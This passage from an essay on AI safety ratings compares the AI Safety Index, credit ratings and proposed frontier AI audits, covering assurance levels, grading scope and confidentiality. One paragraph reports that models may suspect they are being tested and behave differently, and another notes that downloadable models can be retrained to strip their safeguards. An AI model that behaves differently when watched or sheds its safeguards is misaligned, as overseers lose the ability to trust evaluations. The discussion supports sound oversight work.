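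The Summer 2026 edition had the same problem. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the Institute had chosen which companies to assess. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June but did not publish the Index until July. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 by 22 June. The delay matters most for the six indicators on risk assessment and the four on safety benchmarks, because they concern each company's current flagship model.

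Frequent model releases make a rating harder to keep accurate, but credit agencies offer a partial solution. They can change a grade on any day, as Moody's did with Wirecard. A panel of seven volunteers can't meet every time a company releases a model. The Institute's staff could instead name the model behind each grade and mark the grade as out of date when the company replaces that model.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks", so they say auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings and withdraw any finding whose assumptions no longer hold. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and software to watch for changes in between. The Index could easily review governance at regular intervals, since a company's legal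 structure and whistleblowing rules seldom change between editions.

### Company, policy or model?

Credit raters grade a company and each of its bonds separately, because a financially sound company may still have one poorly protected bond. AI raters also have to choose what to grade. SaferAI grades policies, the AI Safety Index grades companies, and benchmarks score models. These results can easily conflict, since a company with a careful policy can still release an unsafe model.

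A bond's terms usually stay fixed, but an AI model can change after its release. Its developer can alter its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. If the developer lets people download the model, as DeepSeek does, anyone with the right skills can retrain it and remove its safeguards. A grade therefore applies only to the version the rater tested. Companies may also keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, and public tests will not cover those.

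Good behaviour in a test is also less reassuring when a model suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some models often suspect this, and that it is partly why AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory because its engineers had written the software to do that, but an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

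Rating models can still be worthwhile, since outsiders can at least test them for themselves. But a model's grade cannot replace a company's grade, or the reverse. A buyer choosing a chatbot needs the model's grade, while an official worried about what a developer is building needs the company's.

### Audits with deep access

AI developers sometimes have a better reason to withhold information than a drinks company that hides its injury figures, which is usually protecting only itself. If a developer published exactly how it tests whether its models can help make biological weapons, or how its safeguards work, criminals could use the information. Companies therefore often have good reason to withhold the most important evidence, which makes it harder to rate them from public documents.

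Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders seldom learn from public information the precise conditions of a safety test, whether its results hold outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They conclude that assessments based on public information are useful but insufficient, and they propose "frontier AI auditing" instead.

The auditors would be independent experts with secure access to a developer's confidential information. They would check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, relevant regulations and industry best practice. Auditors under the Illinois law, by contrast, will mainly check whether a company has followed the Act and its own framework.

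The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Depending on the depth of the audit, they might inspect the inner workings of models, training methods, the use of computing power and board records, and interview staff. Interviews could help auditors assess a company's safety culture, which the Future of Life Institute admits its Index may undervalue.

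To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and some regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

The proposal sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out any deception serious enough to matter at the highest. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require more confidential information and less trust in the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

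A reader of an ESG grade can't tell whether the rater inspected a factory or copied a figure from the company's website. An audit report with a stated level of assurance would fix this problem by showing how much checking lay behind its conclusions.

Deep access doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, though. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, could read the company's books and approved its accounts year after year. The proposal includes safeguards against this kind of failure, such as rules to stop developers shopping for lenient auditors and a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the board that the US Congress set up for accounting firms after Enron.

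Auditors need standards to audit against, and those for AI safety are still immature. Audits also cost money, so if only careful companies pay for them, their careless rivals gain an advantage. The proposal's contributors also include people with a stake in it, such as staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, and of a company that works on insurance for AI.

### Why keep the public scorecards?

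An auditor with full access to a developer would learn far more about it than the seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index can, but the Index would still do several things that audits don't.

A scorecard does not need a company's permission. The Institute, for example, graded the four companies that ignored its survey. Unless a law requires audits, such companies can decline them, and most of the public evidence about their safety would then come from scorecards and journalists.

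Scorecard reviewers can also criticise the standard itself. An auditor who found Anthropic fully following version 3.0 of its policy would report that it complied, but the Index's reviewers could object that the policy no longer contained a firm promise to pause. They could also mark a company down for its military contracts, or for having no credible plan to control very powerful systems, even where no rule covers the subject.

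Scorecards also make comparison easier. The Index puts nine companies side by side, and anyone who doubts a grade can look up the evidence behind it. With audits, different auditors would report on different companies, and many of the details would stay confidential. A failing public grade would also give journalists and officials a reason to ask why an auditor had approved the company.

The two could support each other. The Index already has indicators on outside testing and on independent review of safety evaluations. It could add one that records which assurance level a developer's latest audit reached, who carried out the audit and whether the developer published any unfavourable findings.
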